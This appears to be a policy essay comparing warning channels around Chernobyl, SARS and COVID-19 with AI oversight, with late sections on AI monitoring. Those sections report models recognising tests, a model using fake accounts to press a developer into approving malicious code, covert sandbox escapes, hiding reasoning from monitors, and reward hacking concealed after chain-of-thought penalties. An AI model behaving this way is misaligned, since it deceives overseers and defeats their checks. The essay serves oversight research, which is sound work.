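
### Ignalina, 1983

Late in 1983, engineers tested the control rods while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and reactor 4 at Chernobyl, the one that later exploded. They found that the reaction sped up slightly as some of the rods entered from the top. The designers had probably known of the effect for years. The Shteynberg commission found a proposal from February 1977 to counter it by inserting short rods from below at the same time. Most stations, including Chernobyl, never adopted the proposal.

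The engineers in charge of the start-ups suggested redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, forbidding operators to pull too many of them all the way out. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and expected a fuller analysis to reveal other dangerous situations.

The design institute replied in a circular of 2 February 1984, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. The institute described the effect accurately but called it "a known phenomenon". It offered the reassurance that the power had never risen when all the rods dropped together, because some of them were always partly inserted. The possible remedies it listed included letting operators completely withdraw no more than 150 rods, and lengthening the joint so that no water was left below the graphite. The circular went to the Kurchatov Institute and to the directors of several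 stations, including Bryukhanov.

The chief designer never changed the rods, and the limit on withdrawing them never entered the operating instructions. The IAEA group thinks people widely believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Even the proposed limit was badly thought out, because according to the Shteynberg commission it would have let operators run the reactor with a reserve of only three to five rods.

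Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he and his staff had been confident the emergency button was very reliable. He may never have read the circular, or he may have read it and felt reassured, since he was trained in heat engineering and it was written by specialists for specialists. When Turko asked for a list of the station's weak points six months later, a letter addressed to its director had already described the most important one.

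In December 1984, a council of several ministries approved plans to bring older RBMKs closer to the safety rules, but its experts overlooked some of the characteristics that later destroyed reactor 4.

Nobody who understood the fault could compel the chief designer to repair it. Until 1984 the safety regulator was a division of the ministry that had designed the reactor. The rules required designers to list every way a reactor broke the safety standards, so that the regulator could approve or refuse each one. Chernobyl's designers listed none, so officially there were no violations and nobody had to compensate for them. Under the American submarine safety program, by contrast, a submarine with missing paperwork has to stay in port.

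The authorities did not lack ideas for making the reactors safer. Less than six weeks after the explosion, they announced their main remedies, which included doubling the minimum reserve to 30 rods and keeping most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. These changes made the reactors less economical, which may explain why nobody had imposed them earlier.

The table sorts the warnings by the four stages.

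| Warning | Noticed | Passed on | Believed | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building flaws, 1978–79 | Yes | Yes, to the Central Committee | Ministry accepted the facts but denied the danger | Some repairs, under the ministry's own control |
| Missing safety systems, 1983–84 | Yes | Yes, within the KGB and to the station's managers | Unclear | Managers had taken no adequate measures by October 1984 |
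| Leningrad accident, 1975 | In part | Not to the energy ministry's stations | By the scientific advisers | More rods and a new limit, but no faster shutdown |
| Rod fault, 1983–84 | Yes | To directors and institutes, but not to operators | Mostly as a minor problem | No |

The Leningrad accident fits well with how people often remember Chernobyl, as a story of silence. The rod fault fits less well, because the designers themselves wrote to the stations about it. A confidential hotline would have added little. Somebody outside the design institute needed the knowledge to see that the fault was serious and the authority to keep the reactors shut down until the designers had dealt with it.

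### What Moscow knew and what it told Vienna

The Soviet leadership learned a good deal once it asked. On 3 July 1986, ten weeks after the explosion, Boris Shcherbina presented the findings of the government's inquiry to the Politburo. He put the operators' mistakes first, but he also reported that the design had serious flaws and that inserting the control rods could at first make the reaction stronger. He called RBMKs "potentially dangerous" and proposed that the country not start building any more. Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute added that specialists had known of the reactor's weakness for 15 years. Savranskaya (2020) concludes in *Top Secret Chernobyl* that from then on the Politburo knew both the design and the staff were at fault.

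This supports the claim that a closed government can learn the truth about a technical failure without the press. But Shcherbina also gave the Politburo plenty of evidence that its routine channels had failed. Chernobyl had had 104 emergency shutdowns in five years, and no one had pulled together the lessons of accidents across the industry. The energy ministry's governing board had not discussed the safety of nuclear stations since 1983. Alexander Meshkov, a deputy minister from the weapons ministry, still insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, answered that the ministry had been repeating this for 30 years and had escaped scientific, state and party control.

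Shcherbina's experts predicted that foreigners would "ostracize" the RBMK if they inspected it. The Soviet government had approved the same design for five large stations.

Outsiders got a different account. Later in July the Politburo published a statement, which The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported under the headline *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* (1986). The KGB had meanwhile listed information about the accident to keep secret, according to the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019). In late August a Soviet delegation took a long report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The report attributed the disaster to an extremely improbable combination of violations by the operators, and the delegation did not reveal the fault in the rods.

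The foreign experts in the IAEA's advisory group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another. Their first report on the accident, INSAG-1, repeated several accusations against the operators that later proved false. For example, Soviet experts had told the group that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, but no such rule had existed. In August 1986 the Politburo therefore understood the accident better than the foreign experts did. Examiners who depend on the organisation they are examining for their facts can easily end up endorsing its version of events.

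The delegation had, however, handed over a good deal of data, and other foreign specialists began to check the Soviet account with their own calculations. The data on how power was distributed through the core implied that steam alone had boosted the reaction less than they had first assumed. Some analysts could not reproduce the sudden rise in power that the Soviet scientists had described, so they searched for an additional cause and found it in the control rods. According to the IAEA, Western analysts were apparently the first to propose this publicly, and Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

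These analysts had no access to the reactor and no cooperation from its designers, but they had numbers to test and could contradict Moscow without risking their careers. That was enough for them to expose, within about a year, a fault that the designers had kept from the public, although reactor 4 had already been destroyed by then.

### Would independent review have prevented it?

INSAG-7 reversed much of the earlier verdict, shifting the emphasis from the operators to the design and to a regulator that could not resist pressure for production. It concluded that the reactor should have had far more independent review, and that the faults "would surely have come to light" if it had. Such review, along with a rule requiring independent approval of changes to designs and procedures, would have done much to prevent the accident.

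The judgement is plausible, but the word "surely" is too strong. The reactor's designers already knew about the rod fault and misjudged how much it mattered. An independent reviewer might have misjudged it too, as the IAEA's group did in Vienna when it accepted the Soviet account. A reviewer would have helped most by refusing a licence until the designers proved that the emergency button worked at every power level and with any number of rods withdrawn. The Shteynberg commission found that the designers had not calculated the reactor's stability below half power, and the fatal test took place far below that.

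A Soviet inspectorate with its own physicists, its own budget and the right to close a station could have worked in complete secrecy, as the US Navy's inspectors largely do. The Soviet government had the experts to staff one, but it would have had to let the inspectorate overrule the ministry that built its nuclear weapons, at a time when the economy needed the stations' electricity.

Limited openness also did little good, because the officials who dismissed a published warning could silence its author, and no one independent could take up his argument. Nikolai Dollezhal, the reactor's designer, warned in a 1979 debate in the party journal *Kommunist* against putting so many nuclear stations near cities. The ministries dismissed his warning as unfounded. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records Gorbachev's complaint that officials then gagged Dollezhal.

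One case cannot show how often internal channels fail. Historians study Chernobyl because its reactor exploded, and warnings that worked leave fewer traces. The security services also chose which KGB papers to publish, and only 20 of the 121 in Tykhyy's summary date from before the disaster. The case also cannot separate the effects of secrecy from those of other pressures on the people involved. Bryukhanov earned double pay for meeting his electricity quota, and his employees' pay depended on output too. A private company in an open country could reward its managers the same way. Openness did not prevent the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, although American operators made far-reaching changes afterwards and the Soviet industry did not act on its lessons.

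It is also uncertain whether outsiders would have found the rod fault in time. Before 1986, foreign specialists had only incomplete published information about the RBMK. They worked out what the rods could do after the explosion, when they were trying to explain it.

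## Did China repair its channels after SARS, and do they cover AI?

The Soviet Union broke up less than six years after Chernobyl, so it had little time to show whether a closed government can repair its internal channels after a disaster. China has had more than twenty years. In 2003 its officials hid the spread of a new lung disease, SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), from their own leaders. The government then built a national network so that hospitals could report without going through local officials. In December 2019 a related virus appeared in Wuhan, and the COVID-19 pandemic began.

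### What officials hid in 2003

SARS first appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. Local officials reported it upwards, and by 20 January 2003 the health ministry had experts in the province. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang described what happened next in testimony printed in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Dangerous Secrets* (2003). On 27 January the experts submitted a report marked top secret. Only the province's most senior health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. The province then sent a bulletin to its hospitals, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year. Any doctor or journalist who reported on the disease before the ministry announced it risked punishment for leaking a state secret. Neighbouring Hong Kong got no warning and soon had its own epidemic.

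Secrecy was only one cause. The experts also did not yet understand the disease, and their report did not describe it as highly contagious or call for strict precautions. By the end of February, nearly half of the 900 cases in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were among health workers.

Officials in Beijing hid more. SARS was spreading there from early March, during the national legislature's annual session, and the city authorities concealed the scale of the outbreak from the party leadership as well as the public. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and refused to give the health ministry its figures until mid-April. On 3 April the health minister announced that there had been only 12 cases in Beijing, although one military hospital had 60 SARS patients.

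Jiang Yanyong, a surgeon at another of the army's hospitals, knew the minister was wrong. *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies* (Feng, 2023) reports that in March his hospital had briefed its staff about SARS and told them to keep quiet during the legislature's session. He wrote to journalists instead. According to PBS (2003), he said colleagues at two hospitals had told him of 106 cases and at least seven deaths in Beijing, when the official figures were 19 and four. On 17 April the party's top leaders ordered honest reporting. Three days later they dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the ministry admitted that the capital had nine times as many cases as it had reported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*. The state kept Jiang under surveillance until he died in 2023.

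His letter probably hastened the change, but it was not the only pressure. China's cabinet had held its first meeting on SARS on 2 April, before his figures appeared in the press, and experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) were already in the country asking to see hospitals. Closed governments are also not the only ones that hide epidemics. Gail Henderson, a medical sociologist who spoke alongside Huang, pointed out that few governments, rich or poor, had been quick to admit the spread of HIV.

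### A network that went past local officials

The new network opened in 2004. A hospital entered a patient's details into a computer, and health officials in Beijing could see them at once, without waiting for the county, city and province to pass them on. *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*, a study that uses the network's data, gives the reporting deadlines as two hours from diagnosis for the most serious diseases, including SARS, and 24 hours for the others. A senior health official said in Xinhua's *National health response teams capable of covering all provincial regions of China* (2023) that the average report used to take five days and now takes four hours. Staff at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) watched the reports around the clock.

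The reporting system worked well for diseases that doctors could name. Evaluations between 2005 and 2015 found that hospitals failed to report 4% to 23% of cases of the diseases the law lists. In one study, software that searched the reports for unusual clusters detected every dengue outbreak, after a median of three days, according to the review *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*. In November 2019, China CDC alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases.

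Doctors cannot report a new disease by name, so the network had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. It covered patients with a fever, signs of pneumonia on a scan, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. Doctors rarely used it. Xiang, Havers and colleagues (2013), in *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology*, counted 1,016 reports from all of China in just over nine years. In an earlier study, six hospitals had admitted 442 patients who met the definition in a single year.

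In the spring of 2013, during an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu, the government let samples go straight to laboratories instead of waiting for expert committees to review each case. Doctors then reported 1,118 patients in five weeks, about a hundred times the previous rate. The simpler procedure probably helped. Publicity probably did too, since 90% of the reports came from provinces that already had bird flu, which have only 43% of the population. The extra cases soon strained the laboratories, and the government brought the committees back.

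Three years later, Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019) checked for cases that doctors were not reporting. For *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, staff read the records of everyone admitted to two hospitals with a respiratory infection over three months. They found 335 patients who met the definition, none of whom the hospitals had reported to the national system. One case got past a supervisor, a director and the hospital's expert committee and reached the local disease control centre, but it went no further after a flu test came back negative.

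Doctors failed to report mainly because they didn't know about the system or had little reason to use it, rather than out of fear. In 76% of interviews, the doctor had not known that the system existed, and national training had stopped in 2008. Reporting a patient also meant extra work, and doctors usually learned nothing useful in return. A doctor at a Wuhan fever clinic later told the South China Morning Post that "there is no gain for you if you report" and that nobody would blame a doctor who didn't. Levitt and Snyder's model predicts that people will withhold bad news when delivering it leaves them worse off, and here a little paperwork was enough to deter doctors.

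More training would not have solved the whole problem. The researchers estimated that if every Chinese hospital had reported every patient who met the definition, there would have been hundreds of thousands of reports a year, far more than anyone could investigate. A category broad enough to include an unknown danger also includes many harmless cases. The AI equivalent might be a rule to report any model behaviour that nobody can explain.

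China CDC's own staff led both studies, and the second came out in September 2019, three months before the outbreak in Wuhan. That spring the centre's director, Gao Fu, had said he was very confident nothing like SARS would happen again. In July the centre held an exercise in which more than 8,200 officials practised tracing a feverish traveller from abroad and notifying Beijing. The exercise tested how fast officials could report an imported disease, which would embarrass nobody, but not whether they would report one that had started in their own city.

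### Wuhan, December 2019

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new disease quickly. On 16 December Ai Fen, a senior doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient whose high fever did not respond to any medicine she tried. By 27 December several hospitals had reported unexplained pneumonia to local disease control centres, and a company in Guangzhou had identified a new coronavirus in a sample from Ai's hospital. These dates come from *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which is adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang. On 29 December another hospital reported seven patients to the city and provincial health commissions. Three of them belonged to one family and had no known connection to the Huanan seafood market, where many other cases seemed to have started. This suggested that the disease might spread between people.

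Nobody entered these patients in the national network. Hospitals could have done so directly, but they also answer to party officials. Over the years they had got used to asking local health authorities before reporting a troublesome infection, according to The New York Times' *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed* (2020). Those authorities had counted 25 cases by 30 December and kept them out of the network. The disease network depended on doctors being willing to enter cases, whereas the air monitors China installed after 2012 send in their readings automatically.

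Beijing learned of the outbreak through a leak. On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices that asked them to report their cases and demanded secrecy. Somebody posted the notices online the same day, and Gao saw them that evening while scanning group chats. He telephoned the head of Wuhan's disease control centre and learned that case numbers were well above the reporting threshold, Yang writes in Good Authority's *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19* (2020). Gao alerted the National Health Commission, which had replaced the health ministry, and the first experts were in Wuhan by the next morning. People abroad heard at almost the same time through *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), an alert from the international outbreak-reporting service ProMED that passed on Chinese reports about the cases.

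Doctors who had warned one another got into trouble. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Ai's hospital, told colleagues on 30 December about patients with a SARS-like illness. The health commission and the hospital reprimanded him early the next morning, and police later made him sign a promise not to spread rumours. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced they had punished eight "rumormongers", and national television broadcast the news the next day.

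### What leaders knew in January 2020

The first cases finally entered the network on 3 January, but local officials now filtered them in another way. They counted only patients who had been to the market or in close contact with another such patient, which excluded the patients who could best have shown that the disease was spreading between people. They also made doctors wait for officials to confirm each case. On 9 January staff at one university hospital entered two cases themselves. The system showed that the submission had gone through, but then the cases vanished. Local officials registered no cases with China CDC from 5 to 17 January, according to internal bulletins that the Associated Press obtained and the Macau Daily Times described.

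National officials also knew more than they told the public.

| Date | Inside the government | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | National experts arrive in Wuhan | City announces 27 cases of viral pneumonia but does not mention a new coronavirus |
| 5–6 January | A Shanghai team sequences the virus and warns the National Health Commission; China CDC starts a Level II emergency response | City announces 59 cases and "no clear evidence" of spread between people |
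| 7 January | President Xi Jinping gives instructions on the outbreak to the party's top leaders | No details, then or since |
| 14–15 January | Health commission briefs provinces in secret and sends them 63 pages of guidance; China CDC moves to Level I | City calls the risk of sustained spread between people low |
| 18 January | New secret guidance admits that the outbreak is spreading | City announces four new cases |
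| 20 January | Experts have told senior officials that the situation is grave | A well-known SARS doctor, Zhong Nanshan, confirms on television that people are infecting one another |

In the secret briefing on 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, according to a memo quoted in The Standard's *China memo pointed to virus spreading between people*. Thailand had confirmed a case the day before, the first outside China. The Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) concluded that Beijing needed this case to recognise the danger because officials inside China had muffled earlier warnings. More than 3,000 people caught the virus in the six days after the briefing. A study cited by The New York Times estimated that aggressive action a week earlier could have cut infections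 by two-thirds. That figure is for control measures such as closing the city, so an earlier public warning alone would presumably have achieved less.

The Chinese government denies suppressing information and says it reported the outbreak to the WHO immediately, Fox News reported. A government white paper said China had released detailed information as early as possible and had strict rules against withholding or delaying reports, according to the National Health Commission's *China establishes strict, efficient COVID-19 information release system* (2020). Officials in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, maintained that they had forwarded the cases promptly, and they gave an award to the doctor whose hospital had reported the seven patients on 29 December. Xi admitted that the response in some places had been disorderly, and the leadership replaced the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan.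 Wuhan's mayor said he had needed approval from above to disclose more.

Part of the official account is accurate. China informed the WHO's Beijing office on 31 December, less than a day after Gao saw the notices and much faster than in 2003. But the leaked documents show that people withheld information despite the rules against it. Wuhan was not solely to blame, since an official of the National Health Commission told the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 1 January not to release its test results.

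Mistaken beliefs also contributed to the failure, so critics can go too far if they assume that leaders understood the danger from the start and simply hid it. Yang (2026) argues in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that officials and experts had plenty of data but were too attached to the idea that people caught the virus at the market. A virologist at China CDC said that Wuhan's leaders seemed to expect the outbreak to fade away as bird flu usually did. A faster network would not have prevented these errors. Fear and error also reinforced each other, because the narrow counting rules excluded the cases that would have corrected the experts' mistake.

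People outside Wuhan's chain of command supplied much of the correction. Yang credits researchers in Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Shanghai, the cases found in Thailand and Japan, and visiting experts from Hong Kong and Taiwan who asked awkward questions about particular patients. On 16 January Yuen Kwok-yung, a professor in Hong Kong, sent Gao evidence that the disease was passing between people. Three days later he was on the expert team that took the same conclusion to Beijing. We can't know how long Beijing would have waited without the leak, because the province already had reports and might have passed them on within days. But the national network had been running for 15 years when its director learned of the outbreak from social media.

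### A second repair

China then tried again, slowly at first. The health commission published a draft revision of the infectious disease law in October 2020, but the legislature did not pass the final version until April 2025. Yang blames the delay partly on the zero-COVID policy. While the government was presenting its response as a triumph, it was reluctant to examine the first weeks of the outbreak. The leaders of a secret AI program that has just had a success may be equally reluctant to examine a near miss.

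The new law took effect on 1 September 2025. It lets officials use the strictest controls against a disease before anyone has identified its cause, and it bans interference with reporting. A second law, on public health emergencies, followed in November and was drafted to shield people who report in good faith. Hospitals must now also watch for unexplained illness and for changes in the number of fever clinic visits. Officials collect other signals, such as online medicine sales and tips from the public. In February 2026 the government announced rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak, which might give doctors who once saw no gain in reporting a reason to do so.

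Sales data should be harder to suppress than a doctor's report, because no local official has to decide whether to report each purchase. Somebody still has to interpret the data, and a jump in cough medicine sales usually means ordinary flu. City and provincial governments also still hold authority over local disease control centres. Echowall noted that China CDC had no power to warn the public in 2020, because that decision belonged to the National Health Commission.

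Yang gives a "qualified yes" to the question of whether China would do better next time. He expects improvement mostly in the middle and later phases of an outbreak. In the first uncertain days, which matter most for early warning, an official who raises the alarm may still be risking his career.

### Which AI dangers Chinese companies must report

China has no publicly known counterpart for AI to its disease network. The closest equivalent is a set of rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. They apply to all network operators in China, including foreign companies, once an incident is large enough. One threshold is a leak of more than a million people's personal information, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework*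 (2025). The rules mostly standardise duties that already existed under older laws, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025).

The reporting deadlines are short, though summaries of them differ. ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025) gives one hour for operators of critical infrastructure and four hours for everyone else. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) gives one hour for serious incidents and 30 minutes for the most critical. Reports of the most serious incidents go to the internet regulator and the police, according to Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents* (2025).

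Some AI accidents would clearly qualify. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or the data in them, and the cause can be a software defect as well as an attack. If an AI agent wiped the records of a large hospital group, the operator would probably have to report it within hours. But if a laboratory found that its new model hides its abilities from testers, or could break into a power grid if allowed to, these rules would seem to require no report, because the model has not harmed any network yet. Leaders need to hear about a dangerous model before it causes an accident. It is unclear whether any other Chinese rule obliges a developer to report such a test result.

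### Scientists who advise the leadership

China's leaders can also hear about AI dangers from scientists. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher, briefed the Politburo. Later that year he warned at the World AI Conference that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China. What he told the Politburo about this danger is not public.

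Several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the experts behind it appeared genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and saw signs in a speech by Xi that they might be influencing the leadership. The speech is suggestive, but a leader can repeat a phrase about safety without having been told about any particular model.

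Another possible channel is a group that sets AI safety standards. It first met in March 2026 under its chairman Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who called for anticipating frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #26* (Concordia AI, 2026) lists his deputies as coming from the national computer emergency team, a government-linked research academy, a police research institute and a state centre that tests information security. These people are well placed to notice a technical danger and report it, but most of them work for bodies that answer to the government. Zhou's lab also develops AI models, so he might one day have to judge a danger in his own work.

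The advisers do not all agree on how urgent the problem is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI also runs its own tests of leading models. In May 2026 it reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Publishing such results gives Chinese leaders a second opinion, though Concordia presumably can't test a model that a developer keeps to itself.

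### Military and secret programs

It is unknown whether any of these routes would carry a warning out of a Chinese military or secret AI program. The published summaries of the incident rules leave unclear whether the armed forces must report to the internet regulator. China's military laboratories may have their own inspectors, as the US Navy does, but if they do, the inspectors' powers and record are secret. It is also unknown whether Zheng, Zhou or the safety association's experts can see test results from classified systems. The leadership might learn of a danger from an internal reference report, but only if a journalist had discovered the danger, and outsiders would be unlikely to see the report for decades.

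The SARS epidemic gives some reason for doubt. In 2003, army hospitals treating patients a short drive from the health ministry withheld their figures from it for about six weeks, even though both had good reason to stop the epidemic.

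## Is danger in an AI program harder to see from inside?

Someone has to notice a sign of danger before anyone can give a warning. At Chernobyl, engineers saw the reaction speed up as the control rods went in, and in Wuhan a doctor had a patient whom no medicine seemed to help. A secret AI program may have very few people in a position to notice such signs, and the systems they watch can behave differently when observed. Candid reports and fearless inspectors help much less if nobody has seen the danger.

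### A few dozen judges

In an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader and a former OpenAI researcher, argued in detail against secret AI development. He guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after it first existed, and predicted that leaders would wait longer once their systems could do AI research. He also argued that a secret AI project would need fewer people than earlier secret projects. He mentioned Dragonfly, Google's work on a censored search engine for China, and Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, both of which Google employees protested against.

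A few dozen people would judge whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of leaders and officials would decide which of their worries were plausible and which remedies had too many drawbacks. Suppose a researcher proposes retraining the system so that people can follow its thinking. Retraining would take months and make the system less capable, and it might not work. The system also seems to behave well already. Kokotajlo expects leaders to lean towards the answer that lets them believe they have not been taking huge risks.

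Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

In the last step of Kokotajlo's argument, this group overrules an employee. If she goes to the president, he will probably see her as a traitor, because the company's leaders have already asked for his help in keeping the technology from China. He cannot evaluate the technical argument, and every expert he consults might leak. The White House might even help discredit her. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

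Kokotajlo thinks, though not confidently, that the most likely result is a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, that the small group believes is safe. The early steps of the argument are stronger than the last one, because a shortage of witnesses and a shared gatekeeper would weaken any channel. A president could also order an independent check, but only if they knew about the program. The Politburo asked about Chernobyl's reactor only after the explosion, and it then learned a great deal.

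### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad for humanity because it would intensify the race between developers, which someone who cut corners on safety might win. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He also used to think the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to build AGI first, but came to expect that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

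He does not want developers to publish model weights. He favours a compromise in which the public would know what the newest systems can do, and outside scientists could study them and criticise the developer's safety argument. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

Several readers disagreed in replies to the AI Futures Project's essay, reproduced on the forum GreaterWrong. One argued that disclosure would speed up other American companies, which presumably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published results could show them which research directions work and help them raise money. Another reader answered that a disclosure rule would apply to every company, so the important question is whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety. Nobody in the exchange had data on that.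 Another concern was that the companies that guard their secrets best may also spend the most on safety, so forced disclosure would hurt them most.

One commenter thought openness would not spread power, because telling the president everything would put him in control instead of the developers, and no existing voting system could give humanity as a whole a real say. Another doubted that secrecy would hide much, since anyone in the field can guess what the next advances will be. A reply elsewhere in the thread partly answers this doubt. People in the industry and their investors may know roughly what is happening, but everyone else can dismiss it as hype unless a credible source confirms it, so rumours can spread widely without leading anyone to act.

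Most of these objections are about the downsides of openness. They don't show that a few dozen insiders would notice a dangerous system. Whether insiders would notice depends on how good their evidence is.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better when it is being tested, unlike a submarine's pipe joint. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, wrote about this in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (November 2026). ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, reports that in 85% of runs OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests.

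A harmless model can also recognise a test, so the figure does not show that this one is dangerous, but it does make a good result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a director thinks a system is 80% likely to be safe, and an unsafe system would misbehave only when it failed to recognise a test. If an unsafe system would recognise 85% of tests, a pass would raise the director's confidence to just 82%. If an unsafe system would pass only one test in ten, the same result would raise it to 98%. Repeating the test helps only if the system sometimes fails to recognise it.

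After Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts in an AISI evaluation to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models' awareness explains the improvement, a company could see its safety scores improve every year while its systems became no safer.

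Outside testers, including AISI, face the same difficulty. More testers should still help, because a system that recognises one company's usual tests may not recognise an outsider's. AISI told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

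### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and inspectors can read it for signs of misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reading this reasoning could catch far more cheating than watching a model's actions and answers alone, and that a weaker model could do the reading. But the written reasoning is useful only while it reflects what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, called such monitoring a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their own decisions might destroy it.

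AISI has since tracked monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

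AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a general reader, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives many of the figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before it could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. An inspector has less to read when a model can solve harder problems without written reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

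AISI also told models to try to get out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a system can reach. An automated monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

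These experiments measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do these things in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The director of a secret program would have trouble telling whether its models were getting safer, because the growing difficulty of monitoring them removes much of the evidence.

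### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Developers can damage this evidence without meaning to. Models in training sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

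*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and did not produce any model Google sells. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training. The figures below assume that the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount.

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
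|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Words about shortcuts, start = 100 | 100 | 39 |

A manager who counted only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. The number of words also fell much more than the number of shortcuts the model mentioned. Presumably it mentioned many of them more briefly or blandly, as Chinese officials did when they described public anger as "tending toward the negative".

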